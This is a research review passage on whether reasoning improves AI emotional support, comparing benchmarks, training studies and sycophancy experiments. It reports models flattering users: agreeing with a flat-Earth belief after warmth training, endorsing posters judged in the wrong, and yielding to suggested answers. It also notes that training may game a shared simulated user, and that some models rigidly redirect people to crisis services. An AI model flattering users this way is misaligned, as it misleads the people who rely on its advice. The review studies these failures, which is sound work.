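In SAGE, Zhang and colleagues tested two models with thinking on and off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 61.3 with thinking and 54.8 without, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 65.9 and about 53. The gains were smaller when Gemini 2.5 played the user, from 71.5 to 74.3 for Claude and from 83 to 88 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Differences of a few points over 100 conversations could be due to chance, but both models scored higher with thinking whichever model played the user.

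The leaderboard in their paper is very weak evidence that reasoning makes a model worse at emotional support, because other parts of training affect the scores so much. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which answers directly, came first with 79.9, while o3, a reasoning model, scored 62.7. But the August 2024 version of GPT-4o also answers directly, and it scored only 31.8. Reasoning can't explain the 48-point gap between the two versions, which is several times the effect of thinking in Claude or Gemini.

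The ranking soon changed, and it also depends on the kind of conversation. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had overtaken GPT-4o by June 2025, scoring 82.4. It also extends SAGE to casual chat, where o3 scored 83.0 and GPT-4o scored 80.9. GPT-4o fully satisfied the user more often than o3 did (74% of conversations against 66%), but it also failed more often (17% against 9%).

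### Training a small model on the emotion score

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to use SAGE's simulated user for training. They started with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that did very badly on the test. It scored 13.3, and the user's score ended below 10 in 76% of its conversations.

The model practised on 500 scenarios with the same eight hidden intentions. At the end of each conversation, its reward was the user's final emotion score divided by 100:

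*r* = *e*(final) / 100

If the user finished at 72, the reward was 0.72. Wang and colleagues call these rewards verifiable because the simulator follows fixed steps and writes out its reasons. However, the number still comes from a language model's judgement, so a program can't check it the way it can check a mathematics answer.

One version of the model had to write its thoughts before every reply and received no reward if it left out the thinking section, while the other replied directly. The researchers trained both with two algorithms, GRPO and PPO. GRPO made four attempts at each conversation and compared each one with the average of the four, as is usual in training on mathematics problems. PPO ran each conversation once. It normally compares the result with a prediction from a second network.

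| | Emotional support (0–100) | User reached 100 | User fell below 10 | Casual chat (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO, direct reply | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO, thinking | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO, direct reply | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO, thinking | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |

Most of the improvement did not require thinking. Training without thinking raised the score by 48 points with PPO and 55 with GRPO. Thinking then added 17.5 points with PPO and 3.7 with GRPO.

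The GRPO difference is small enough to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because Wang and colleagues elsewhere give the thinking model's score as 77.7, which would make the gain 9.4 points. The PPO difference is much larger, but the researchers describe a "catastrophic collapse" in the direct model's score on a sample of 30 test conversations during PPO training, which thinking prevented. Some of the 17.5 points may therefore reflect a training run that went badly rather than a lasting disadvantage of replying directly.

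### Insight with thinking, practical help without

The two PPO models also developed different strengths. A language model rated their conversations from 1 to 5 on five abilities. The thinking model did well on empathic depth (3.56), which means recognising feelings the user hasn't stated, and on core insight (3.44), which means piecing together what the user needs from what they say. The direct model did best at constructing practical solutions (3.77).

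In one example of this difference, a user proposed an idea at work and their boss dismissed it in front of everyone. The user's hidden intention is to receive sincere praise and feel that someone is determined to support them. The thinking model gradually infers this. In its reasoning before one reply, it writes that the user needs affirmation "now more than ever", and the reply tells them that speaking up took courage.

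The direct model offers to go through the idea together that evening. The user hints that they would rather hear that someone believes in them, but the model responds with a plan for improving the presentation. When the user hints again, it tells them to get the material ready first. Its suggestions are reasonable but the wrong kind of help for this user. It also offers to meet for a bite to eat, which a chatbot can't do. The training prompt told both models that they were chatting with a friend, and the simulator did not object to the invitation.

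Most of the thinking notes in this example are only one or two sentences about how the user feels and what they want, while a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens about a mathematics problem. RLVER is therefore evidence for briefly considering the other person before replying, not for long reasoning.

Wang and colleagues write that models trained without thinking tend to use stock phrases such as "You're not alone". The thinking model's sample replies contain very similar phrases, so thinking did not eliminate scripted empathy.

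### Training with a more guarded user

The researchers then made the simulated user harder to please. This guarded user revealed less about their needs and responded well only if the chatbot directly addressed their hidden intention. Given the same replies, the ordinary user reacted positively to 52.4% and the guarded user to 33.1%.

Wang and colleagues trained new models with the guarded user, using PPO, and tested all the models with both users.

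| Score (0–100), direct → thinking | Tested with ordinary user | Tested with guarded user |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with ordinary user | 61.7 → 79.2 | 47.7 → 59.6 |
| Trained with guarded user | 19.8 → 66.4 | 25.9 → 44.7 |

The direct model improved little from training with the guarded user, scoring 19.8 compared with the untrained model's 13.3. The thinking model still reached 66.4.

Wang and colleagues conclude that thinking makes a model more robust, but the table supports this only for training. When the models trained with the ordinary user were tested with the guarded one, the thinking model's score fell by 19.6 points and the direct model's by 14.0, although the thinking model scored higher in both tests.

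A likely explanation is that a guarded user rarely gives a good reward, so a model has to produce a suitable reply by chance before it can learn from it. Reasoning about what the user might want could help the model try more varied replies and find one that works. But direct PPO training was unstable even with the ordinary user, so the collapse may be partly due to the algorithm. The researchers did not report the same experiment with GRPO.

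### Different instructions and a shared judge

The comparison between thinking and direct replies is flawed because the prompts for the two versions differ in more than the thinking. Both ask for warm, casual replies, but the direct version's prompt adds that natural replies are usually brief, that grammar can be flexible, and that the model should use interjections and colloquial expressions. The thinking version's prompt leaves out these additions and instead tells the model to consider emotionally intelligent strategies.

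These instructions alone could produce some of the differences. The direct model's first reply in the example begins "Oof, sounds like that hit you kinda hard", which is the style its prompt asked for. It is hard to show much insight into someone's situation in a brief, slangy message. A fair test would give both versions the same style instructions.

A second problem is that DeepSeek-V3 simulated the user in both training and testing. The test scenarios were new, but the models had been trained throughout on what this simulator responds well to. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 82.4, had no such training. Wang and colleagues' claim that their small model rivals the largest commercial ones is therefore unconvincing, especially since its best version scored only 62.1 on casual chat, about 20 points below Gemini, GPT-4o and o3.

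The shared simulator probably inflated the scores of both versions, which doesn't by itself explain why the thinking version did better. But the simulator could still have favoured the thinking version, because that version is prompted to work out how to improve the user's mood, and the simulator rewards improved mood. A model that reasons might become better at understanding people, or only better at guessing the hidden intentions in this set of scripts. Conversations with real people could show which, but the study had none.

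### What four steps of reasoning add

Other researchers give the model a fixed set of reasoning steps. In *CARE*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ESConv, a collection of 1,300 English conversations between crowdworkers. In each conversation, one worker described a problem and the other, after brief training, offered support. Labels show which of eight strategies the supporter used, such as asking a question, offering reassurance or talking about their own experience.

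Before each reply, CARE writes a chain of thought with four parts. For the message about the wedding, they might be:

1. Context: the user was ill and missed the wedding, and the sister hasn't replied for six weeks.
2. Cognition: the user may believe that the sister thinks they didn't care enough to come.
3. Emotion: the user probably feels guilty and anxious.
4. Support plan: ask whether the mother passed on the message.

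DeepSeek-R1 wrote the example chains for training. The researchers kept a chain only if its plan matched the human supporter's strategy, which left 8,186 of 12,759 examples. They used the remaining examples for reinforcement learning, in which the model received a reward of 1 if it wrote all four parts in order and chose the human supporter's strategy, and 0 otherwise.

CARE chose the same strategy as the human supporter 30.3% of the time with all four parts and 26.3% of the time with none. Removing any one part lowered accuracy only slightly, to between 29.6% and 30.1%. Removing the part about emotions changed it by less than 0.2 points. Some reasoning evidently helped the model, but this particular sequence was not necessary.

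Three annotators with PhD-level expertise in psychology also compared replies in 100 cases. In 84% of comparisons, they preferred CARE to a model trained on the same conversations without reasoning. This is stronger evidence of better support than the strategy scores, because people judged the replies directly. But it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because CARE also had reinforcement learning and learned from reasoning chains written by a much larger model, and the other model had neither.

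The paper's case study is less persuasive. A user has lost their job and feels like an outcast. The original human supporter tells them not to worry too much and to focus on finding a job, and Zhu and colleagues criticise this for playing down the user's concern. They praise CARE's reply for challenging the user's distorted thinking, but the reply they print is almost word for word the same as the supporter's. They may have printed the wrong text, but the printed example does not support their claim.

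*HEART* (2026), a comparison of human and model supporters, raises doubts about using ESConv as a standard. It ranked the original ESConv replies last of 18 entries, and they won only 11% of their comparisons. A model that chooses the same strategy as the ESConv supporters is therefore not necessarily giving good support.

### Combining several kinds of support

People offering support often do more than one thing in a single message, such as saying that six weeks of silence would upset anyone and then asking what the mother said. In ESConv, about 18% of the supporters' messages combine two or more strategies. In *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026) trained models to do the same. One method, All-in-One, writes the whole message at once. The other, One-by-One, adds one strategy at a time and decides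 after each whether to stop.

This study uses the same four reasoning steps as CARE but tests whole conversations, with GPT-5 playing the person in distress. After each message, GPT-5 also rates how much the person's distress has eased. A conversation succeeds if this rating passes a threshold within ten turns. The table shows the success rates over 130 conversations.

| Successful conversations (%) | All-in-One | One-by-One |
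|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 17.7 | 16.2 |
| With reasoning | 32.3 | 26.2 |
| With reasoning and reinforcement learning | 34.6 | 40.0 |

A model limited to one strategy per message succeeded in 13.8% of conversations. Allowing several strategies added only 2 to 4 percentage points. The reasoning step added about 15 points to one method, raising its successes from 23 to 42, and about 10 points to the other, raising its successes from 21 to 34.

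Part of this gain could come from extra training. Four large models each wrote reasoning chains for the same messages, so the models that reasoned trained on about four times as many examples. In a smaller experiment, the All-in-One model learned from only one of the four sets of chains. It matched the human supporters' strategies exactly in 26.7% to 28.5% of messages, compared with 23.6% without reasoning and 29.7% with all four sets. About half or more of the gain thus remained with a single set, which suggests that the reasoning examples themselves help. The researchers did not repeat this check for successful conversations.

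The success rate is a strange measure because it relies on GPT-5's assessment, yet GPT-5 succeeded in none of the conversations when it acted as the supporter. DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen3 model also never succeeded, while a much smaller model trained on crowdworkers' messages often did. GPT-5 also wrote some of the reasoning chains used in training, which may have raised the small models' success rates under its assessment.

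Three people then ranked conversations from three of the systems. They preferred the two models that combined reasoning, several strategies and reinforcement learning over the model limited to one strategy. But they ranked All-in-One above One-by-One, the reverse of GPT-5's order. They did not compare the same method with and without reasoning, so the clearest evidence for the reasoning step comes from the simulated user.

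### Models compared with human supporters

HEART gives a better idea of how models compare with people. Both people and models wrote the next message, in one to three sentences, for 300 unfinished conversations, mostly from ESConv. The 12 human writers included crowdworkers and clinicians. Human judges then compared the messages in pairs without knowing who had written them.

The judges preferred the model's message in 46.8% of comparisons between a model and a person, and the person's in 35.8%, with the rest tied. Excluding ties, the models won about 57% of the time, a clear but modest lead. They lost that lead in 20 conversations where the person seeking support was angry or resisted help. The human supporters in those conversations were more likely to acknowledge the tension or set limits, while the models tended to repeat reassurance and suggestions.

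GPT-5 came first in HEART's overall ranking, although it had never succeeded as a supporter when GPT-5 also played the person being supported. A model from Hippocratic AI, which employs some of HEART's researchers, came second. OpenAI's o3 came third and GPT-4o eleventh, whereas SAGE ranked GPT-4o above o3. HEART's ranking dates from February 2026, so it doesn't include the strongest models from later that year.

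The two results for o3 and GPT-4o may not conflict. HEART doesn't specify which version of GPT-4o it used, and o3 easily beat the older version in SAGE as well. HEART's three-sentence limit may also have helped o3 by leaving no room for its usual lists of explanations and exercises. If so, o3's lower score in SAGE reflects how it presented its help more than a failure to understand the user.

HEART doesn't establish whether reasoning improves emotional support. It reports that chains of thought were disabled, but o3 has no setting that turns off its reasoning, so it isn't clear what was disabled. HEART also found that models with higher scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding tended to write better support messages (correlation 0.70). However, Gemini 3 Pro and o3 had the same general score and ranked ten places apart.

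HEART's judges also read other people's conversations and chose the message that seemed most natural and empathic. A message that reads well to a judge may do little for the person in distress. HEART suggests that a slightly awkward reply that states a hard truth could be more useful. The study also excluded conversations with explicit plans for self-harm.

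## Loss of warmth and scripted replies

In HEART, the models tended to repeat reassurance and suggestions when the person they were supporting was angry. This wording is kind but can seem generic. Extended reasoning might make replies colder or more formulaic in several ways, each with a different remedy. A model that writes out an analysis just before replying might keep the analytical tone in its reply, in which case turning thinking off would help. Training a model to reason might also change its style permanently, even when it answers directly. And some developers teach their models to consult written rules in the chain of thought, which might lead a model to treat a person as a case to classify.

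### A reply that ticks every box

Suppose a chatbot answers the message about the missed wedding like this: "I'm so sorry you're going through this. Missing your sister's wedding must have been very hard, and it makes sense that her silence hurts. You could write her a letter explaining that you were ill. Family rifts often take time to heal, so be patient, and remember to look after yourself."

A helpline trainer could mark this reply against a checklist and find little missing. It expresses sympathy, restates the problem, accepts the feeling as reasonable and gives some advice. But the user may have mentioned their mother because they wanted to work out whether the sister ever heard about the flu, and the reply doesn't mention her. If so, "Do you know whether your mum actually told her?" would have helped more, although it meets almost none of the items on the checklist.

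A reader can't tell from the reply alone how the model arrived at it. The model could write it without any reasoning because supportive messages in its training data often look like this, or write it after a long chain of thought that went through a list of good practices.

### Ordinary models already follow a template

Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, studied how often models write this kind of reply. They defined ten tactics that a reader can point to in a text, and gave most of them a letter:

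- emotional expression (X), such as "I'm so sorry to hear that"
- paraphrasing what the person said (P)
- validating their feelings (V)
- advice (A) and information (I)
- empowerment (E), such as "You are going to get through this"
- reappraisal (R), which offers another way to see the situation
- self-disclosure, offers of help, and questions

In their first study, human annotators marked every tactic in 303 replies by three models and 290 replies by people with a background in psychology, all answering the same 101 Reddit posts. Each reply's tactics were then coded as a string of letters, which for the reply about the wedding would be XPVAIA.

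The researchers looked for patterns in these strings by hand, guided by a search program. A good pattern had to fit many replies and also account for most of each reply it fitted. They wrote the patterns as regular expressions, a notation that programmers use for searching text. The shortest was:

X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

A question mark means the item is optional, and a plus sign means one or more tactics from the brackets, in any order. So a reply may open with an emotional expression, must then paraphrase or validate, may add another emotional expression or some encouragement, and must then give advice, information or more paraphrasing. XPVAIA fits this whole pattern. The full template adds further rounds of comfort and advice for longer replies.

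A second study tested the template on newer models and 1,000 new posts, using a language model to mark the tactics. The researchers compared the models' replies with the top-rated Reddit comment of at least 100 words under each post.

| Replies that fit the full template (%) | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40.3 | 6.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, then GPT-4o | 83.2 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1, then Llama 3.3 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
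| Qwen2.5, then Qwen3 | 90.1 | 59.9 |

When a model's reply fitted the template, the template accounted for 81% to 92% of the reply on average. The second study is the fairer test because the researchers built the template on data from the first study.

The gap between models and people exists partly because people can write about their own experience, which a chatbot doesn't have. The template has no place for self-disclosure, so a reply that opens with the writer's own story can't fit. In the second study, 68% of the Reddit comments included something about the writer's own experience. The human figures also depend heavily on who is writing. Replies from people with a psychology background fitted the template about six times as often as the Reddit comments did.

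The models' lack of questions is harder to excuse, because a model that hardly ever asks can't find out whether the mother passed on the message. In the first study, between 1% and 11% of each model's replies contained a question, while nearly all contained paraphrasing and advice.

Readers still rated the models' replies as more empathetic than the human ones. In the first study, the three models averaged 4.14 to 4.20 and the human replies 3.71. These ratings compare writers, so they don't show that the template raised the models' scores. Raters also judged each reply separately, while Gueorguieva and colleagues expect people to notice the pattern only after several conversations. If so, it would be a bigger problem for someone who confides in a chatbot every week than for a rater.

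Five of the six models have no thinking mode, so a model doesn't need extended reasoning to write scripted replies. The sixth, Qwen3, followed the template least often, but it differs from Qwen2.5 in much more than its thinking mode, and the study didn't compare its replies with thinking on and off.

### Keeping a character's voice while reasoning

Role-play is a good place to look for a loss of warmth because a model has to keep up a particular voice and an analytical tone would stand out. Feng, Dou and Kong (2025), in *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*, tested 24 models on six benchmarks. Chain-of-thought prompting was more likely to lower scores than raise them on four of the benchmarks and helped on the other two.

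To find out why, the researchers read cases in which a small Qwen2.5 model had done worse with a chain of thought, and they describe two problems. In attention diversion, the model has to analyse and play the character at the same time, and it neglects the character. In linguistic style drift, the structured, formal language of the reasoning carries over into the character's speech. Since they read only failures, the cases can't show how often either problem occurs.

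The researchers' example of the harm is not very convincing. GPT-4 Turbo, playing the pirate Jack Sparrow, is told that his boat is gone. Without a chain of thought, it replies, "Not stolen, mate—temporarily misplaced." With one, it says it will "just steal her back". The researchers prefer the first reply, but the second is hardly cold or formal.

Style drift also can't explain all the losses. One of the four benchmarks on which reasoning tended to hurt is a multiple-choice test about characters' motives, where the model's style doesn't affect the score. Another compares replies word by word with a reference answer, so a lively reply scores lower if it uses different words.

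Feng and colleagues conclude that trained reasoning models are unsuitable for role-play. OpenAI's o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 generally did poorly, and smaller models trained to imitate R1 did worse than the models they were built from. That drop could come from thinking before each reply, from the extra training, or from both.

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran a more useful comparison in *FURINA*, with thinking on and off. Their test puts a character into a group conversation and scores each reply on one of several qualities. One of them, preference alignment (labelled "naturalness" in the table), penalises robotic or repetitive replies, so it comes close to measuring the complaint about scripted answers.

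| Score (0–100), thinking off → on | Overall, English | Overall, Chinese | Naturalness, English | Naturalness, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.4 → 14.0 | 45.6 → 52.4 | 24.1 → 23.3 | 59.7 → 69.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.8 → 27.3 | 63.1 → 69.1 | 20.2 → 38.8 | 78.3 → 82.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22.8 → 31.7 | 60.0 → 69.3 | 32.2 → 45.5 | 72.9 → 81.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 36.2 → 36.5 | 44.0 → 46.3 | 41.7 → 40.9 | 49.1 → 48.6 |

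Thinking raised naturalness in five of the eight comparisons and lowered it by less than a point in the other three. If writing out an analysis made replies robotic, these scores should have fallen. The trained reasoning models also did well, with OpenAI's o3 ranking first in English and DeepSeek-R1 first in Chinese, where it scored twice as high as DeepSeek-V3.

The scoring exaggerates some of these gains. GPT-4.1 compares each reply with a baseline reply and awards 3 points if it is much better, 1 if it is slightly better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it is worse. A model that always ties scores 0.5/3, or about 17 out of 100. A model that is much better a third of the time and worse the rest of the time scores 33, although it loses most of its comparisons. So Qwen3-32B's large gain in English may be partly because thinking made its replies riskier. GPT-4.1's naturalness scores also agreed only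 moderately with human ones (correlation 0.59).

The prompts included a strategy matched to the quality being tested, so thinking may have helped the models follow an instruction to sound natural. People in distress don't normally give a chatbot that instruction.

Thinking caused problems that don't show up in the overall scores. In the Chinese tests where Wu and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with and without thinking, it made every model more likely to invent facts or contradict the character's description. It also helped more with well-known characters than with ones the researchers had made up. In English, it raised Qwen3-8B's score on well-known characters from 13.5 to 17.0 but lowered its score on invented ones from 13.4 to 10.5. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning relies more on information about a character from the model's training than on the details in the prompt. A chatbot's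 user is like an invented character, because the model's only information about them is what they have written. If the same tendency affects emotional support, a thinking model could give a user estranged from a sibling a lively, natural reply that fits the typical case but overlooks what the user said about their mother.

Later methods train models to reason in character. *Character-R1* (2026) uses checks that a program can apply to reward reasoning designed for role-play. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a checklist to grade whether the model reasoned from the character's beliefs and mood, and deducts points for reasoning from generic goals or from what a perfectly rational person would do. Both methods are based on the assumption that a cold or generic performance comes from the kind of reasoning a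 model has learned, and that improving the reasoning works better than removing it.

### When users can see the thinking

Chatbots sometimes show a version of their thinking while the user waits, and this can change how warm the exchange feels. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people each described two problems to a chatbot, one about a habit and one about a difficult feeling. One group saw five seconds of emotionally supportive "thinking" before each reply, such as "I aim to provide the user with a safe and supportive environment". Another group saw thinking that stressed expert knowledge and reliable evidence, and a third saw none.

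| Average rating | No thinking shown | Expert thinking | Supportive thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived empathy (0–100) | 45.8 | 52.2 | 55.6 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 61.7 | 71.6 | 65.4 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.7 |

The thinking text had no effect on the replies. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, wrote the two separately, and the prompt for the reply was the same in all three groups. The experiment therefore measures the effect of showing people thinking text. A few sentences about caring raised perceived empathy by almost 10 points, although the advice that followed was plain, such as "Consider setting aside regular time each week for calls or visits".

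Supportive wording may not account for all of that rise. The group that saw no thinking also had no five-second pause, and several people took the pause as a sign that the chatbot was considering their problem carefully. Expert thinking came with the same pause and mentioned no feelings, yet perceived empathy was 6 points higher than with no thinking, a smaller difference that could be due to chance. The clearest evidence that the wording mattered comes from a subscale about emotional responsiveness, on which supportive thinking scored 49.1, expert thinking 39.2 and no thinking 35.2.

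The display didn't reliably make people want to talk to the chatbot again, and some reacted badly to it. One participant wrote that the thinking had led them to expect a more empathetic and personal answer than they got. Others called it patronising or fake, or were irritated by the wait. A real chain of thought could disappoint people in the same way if it discussed their feelings at length and the reply then didn't mention them.

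The result means that researchers should hide a reasoning model's thinking from raters who judge its warmth, unless they are testing the effect of showing it. Otherwise, raters may credit the reply with warmth that came from the displayed thinking.

### Training for warmth and its cost in accuracy

If training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate, then training it to be more accurate might make it colder. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the first of these effects in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models on the warmer replies, ranging from a small Llama to GPT-4o.

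The warm models' error rates on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The rise was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the researchers' illustration, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat, and the warm model agrees.

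Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). Depending on the model and test, the cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, which is good evidence that the warmth caused the harm.

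Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They repeated the experiment with about ten times as many conversations and a different control, in which they trained the models on the original replies without changing the tone. The table shows each model before training, after this neutral training and after warm training.

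| Before / neutral / warm | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (small version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (%) | 66 / 64 / 60 | 54 / 49 / 45 | 49 / 35 / 44 |
| Common misconceptions (%) | 74 / 65 / 65 | 82 / 73 / 76 | 73 / 70 / 71 |
| Empathy in counselling replies | 3.47 / 3.25 / 4.28 | 3.95 / 3.04 / 4.00 | 3.55 / 3.19 / 4.49 |

Neutral training lowered accuracy about as much as warm training did, and sometimes more. Shi and colleagues blame distribution shift, a mismatch between the long chats used for training and the single factual questions used for testing. Warm training on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests left most scores nearly unchanged.

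Both results can be right. Shi and colleagues used only small models, which further training damages more easily, while Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on larger ones. The neutral control also differs from the warm version in more than tone, because it uses ChatGPT's original replies instead of rewritten ones. If the rewriting also improved the replies in other ways, those improvements would have hidden some of the harm from warmth.

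The reply still found some harm from warm training. It lowered Llama's and Qwen3's general knowledge scores by 4 points more than neutral training did. Even with the better-matched examples, warm training lowered all three models' scores on a test of honesty under pressure, by 9 to 23 points. Each model did better on that test when it was trained to be warm only when the topic called for it. Much of the damage in small models probably comes from badly matched data, but being warm about everything seems to do further harm, mostly to honesty.

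The bottom row of the table is more relevant to coldness. Neutral training made all three models' counselling replies less empathetic, as judged by GPT-4o, although nobody had asked for a colder tone or trained the models to reason more. So training can make a model colder as a side effect. Reinforcement learning on mathematics could plausibly do the same, but neither study tested it. To find out, researchers would have to compare a model's warmth before and after such training, with thinking off both times. The small version of R1 tested here can be taught warmth, since its empathy score rose more than the other two models' did.

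### Rules that a model learns to consult

Reasoning can also affect tone through what a developer teaches a model to reason about. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o-series models to reason over its written safety policies before answering:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives the model many requests together with the text of the relevant policy, so that the chain of thought refers to the policy. A second model filters the results.
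3. It removes the policy text from the prompts and trains the model to reproduce the chains of thought and the answers. The model thus learns to recall the policy by itself.
4. It uses reinforcement learning to improve this reasoning, with a judge model that can see the policies and scores the responses.

Earlier methods used safety policies only to pick good example answers, and the model had to infer the rules from those examples. With deliberative alignment, the rule appears in the chain of thought, and the answer then depends on it. In OpenAI's example, a user sends a coded message asking for a payment method that the police can't trace. The model decodes it, refers to the policy on helping people break the law, and answers, "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that," a fixed formula that is fine for this kind of request.

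The effect on personal messages is less clear. Suppose the user who missed the wedding adds, "I could kill Mum for this." While reasoning, a model might recall a rule about threats of violence, ask whether the mother is safe and suggest a helpline. That reply would follow the rule but miss that the user blames their mother. Reasoning could also prevent this mistake by letting the model notice that the phrase is a figure of speech and the rule doesn't apply. A model that answers at once may react to the word "kill".

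OpenAI's results give some support to the more hopeful view. Its o1 model resisted attempts to trick it into harmful answers better than GPT-4o and other models of the time, and it also refused fewer harmless requests. A rigid model would have refused more of both. However, o1 differs from those models in many ways besides deliberative alignment, and OpenAI's tests measured refusals and harmful answers, not warmth or whether a model noticed what was particular about someone's situation.

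The method doesn't guarantee consistency either. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained small open models in a similar way and found that many requests that got an unsafe answer once got a safe one in more than half of eight attempts.

How rigid such a model is also depends on its rules. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document on how its models should behave. Under the October 2025 version, they should follow instructions except in specific categories that require a refusal or a "safe completion", which helps as far as safety allows (OpenAI, 2025). This leaves more room than a choice between answering and refusing, but the model still has to categorize the message first.

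To test rigidity directly, researchers would train two copies of one model, teaching only one to reason over policies, and give both the same counselling conversations. Some messages would contain alarming words with a harmless meaning, and raters would judge whether each reply addressed what the person had said. None of the experiments described here did this.

Shi and colleagues come closest, with a test that adds emotional remarks to factual questions. The untrained Llama model, which doesn't reason before it answers, fell from 43% to 29% accuracy on medical reasoning when the user sounded sad, angry, happy or desperate. It sometimes followed protocol rigidly, directing people to crisis services instead of answering their medical question. The small DeepSeek-R1 model, which does reason first, fell only from 51% to 45%, but the two models differ in too many ways to credit the reasoning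 for the smaller drop. After training on the better-matched examples, Llama's loss shrank to about 4 points, whether the examples were all warm or varied in tone.

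## Personal advice and conversations with people in distress

A reply can comfort someone without taking a position on what they did, because "it hurts to be let down" is true whoever was at fault. But advice has to recommend something, and the right recommendation may be one the person doesn't want to hear.

Suppose a user writes, "Dana cancelled an hour before my birthday dinner, the third time this month. She always has some excuse about her dad being in hospital. I've blocked her. That was the right call, wasn't it?"

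A model could use its chain of thought to test this story. One illness could explain all three cancellations, a father in hospital is a good reason to miss a dinner, and Dana can't explain herself now that the user has blocked her. But the user knows Dana and may have grounds for doubt that aren't in the message. The model could then express sympathy about the birthday and ask whether the user has any reason to think Dana made up the hospital story.

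But the model could also use its reasoning to find more convincing grounds for agreeing with the user. It might start by noting that the user has already acted and wants support, then add that boundaries are healthy, that three cancellations are a pattern, and that unreliable people often blame their families. Each point is defensible, but the reasoning leaves out the possibility that Dana is telling the truth. The resulting reply would be warm and well argued, and the user could lose a friend because of it.

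Models often take the user's side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted against every poster, but the models still endorsed the posters' actions too often. The readers had also heard only one side, but someone judged to be in the wrong on their own account of events is probably not blameless. In further experiments, including live chats about participants' own past conflicts, sycophantic replies made people less willing to repair the conflict and more dependent on AI advice.

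Disagreeing by default would be no better. If Dana has lied about her father before, telling the user to give her another chance is bad advice. For this reason, *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), which trains models to be less agreeable, also measures whether they become too critical.

*Beacon* (Pandey, Puniya and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of contrasting replies to show that a reply can be sympathetic and still disagree. In one pair, a manager asks whether to write a positive review for a colleague who did poor work during a divorce. The sycophantic reply praises the manager's empathy and recommends the positive review. The other reply says that the colleague's circumstances deserve compassion, but recommends honest feedback and separate offers of support. Human annotators gave the sycophantic reply 2 out of 5 for critical thinking and the other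 reply 5, but they rated the sycophantic one slightly more fluent.

### Does reasoning help a model disagree?

In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026; not the team that studied role-play) tested whether reasoning makes models more or less sycophantic. They gave six models about 3,000 objective questions, mostly on mathematics and general knowledge, and about 3,000 subjective ones with no correct answer. The subjective set included 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague who uses company resources for a personal project.

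Each model first answered without a hint. The researchers then added a suggestion that differed from the model's answer and came either from the user ("I think the answer is...") or from "a Stanford professor". An answer counted as sycophantic if it matched the suggestion. The models answered once directly and once after an instruction to think step by step.

| Sycophantic answers (%), direct → chain of thought | Objective, user's suggestion | Subjective, user's suggestion | Subjective, professor's suggestion |
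|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 → 17 | 1 → 22 | 41 → 42 |
| Gemma 2 | 22 → 14 | 14 → 21 | 64 → 31 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32 → 24 | 32 → 46 | 89 → 55 |
| Llama 3.1 | 51 → 25 | 40 → 38 | 65 → 31 |
| o3-mini | 5 → 1 | 27 → 13 | 82 → 71 |
| Qwen2.5 | 38 → 8 | 41 → 20 | 92 → 46 |

The objective column covers questions the model answered correctly without a hint. The subjective percentages are calculated from the paper's counts of how answers changed, which leave out some questions.

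Feng and colleagues conclude that reasoning generally reduces sycophancy in final decisions. This held for five of the six models on objective questions, and for the same five on subjective questions when the suggestion came from a professor. But personal advice is most like the condition in which the user gives an opinion on a question with no correct answer. In that condition, reasoning made three models more sycophantic and two clearly less so, and it barely changed the sixth. Across all six, it turned 1,834 independent answers into sycophantic ones and did the reverse for 1,705.

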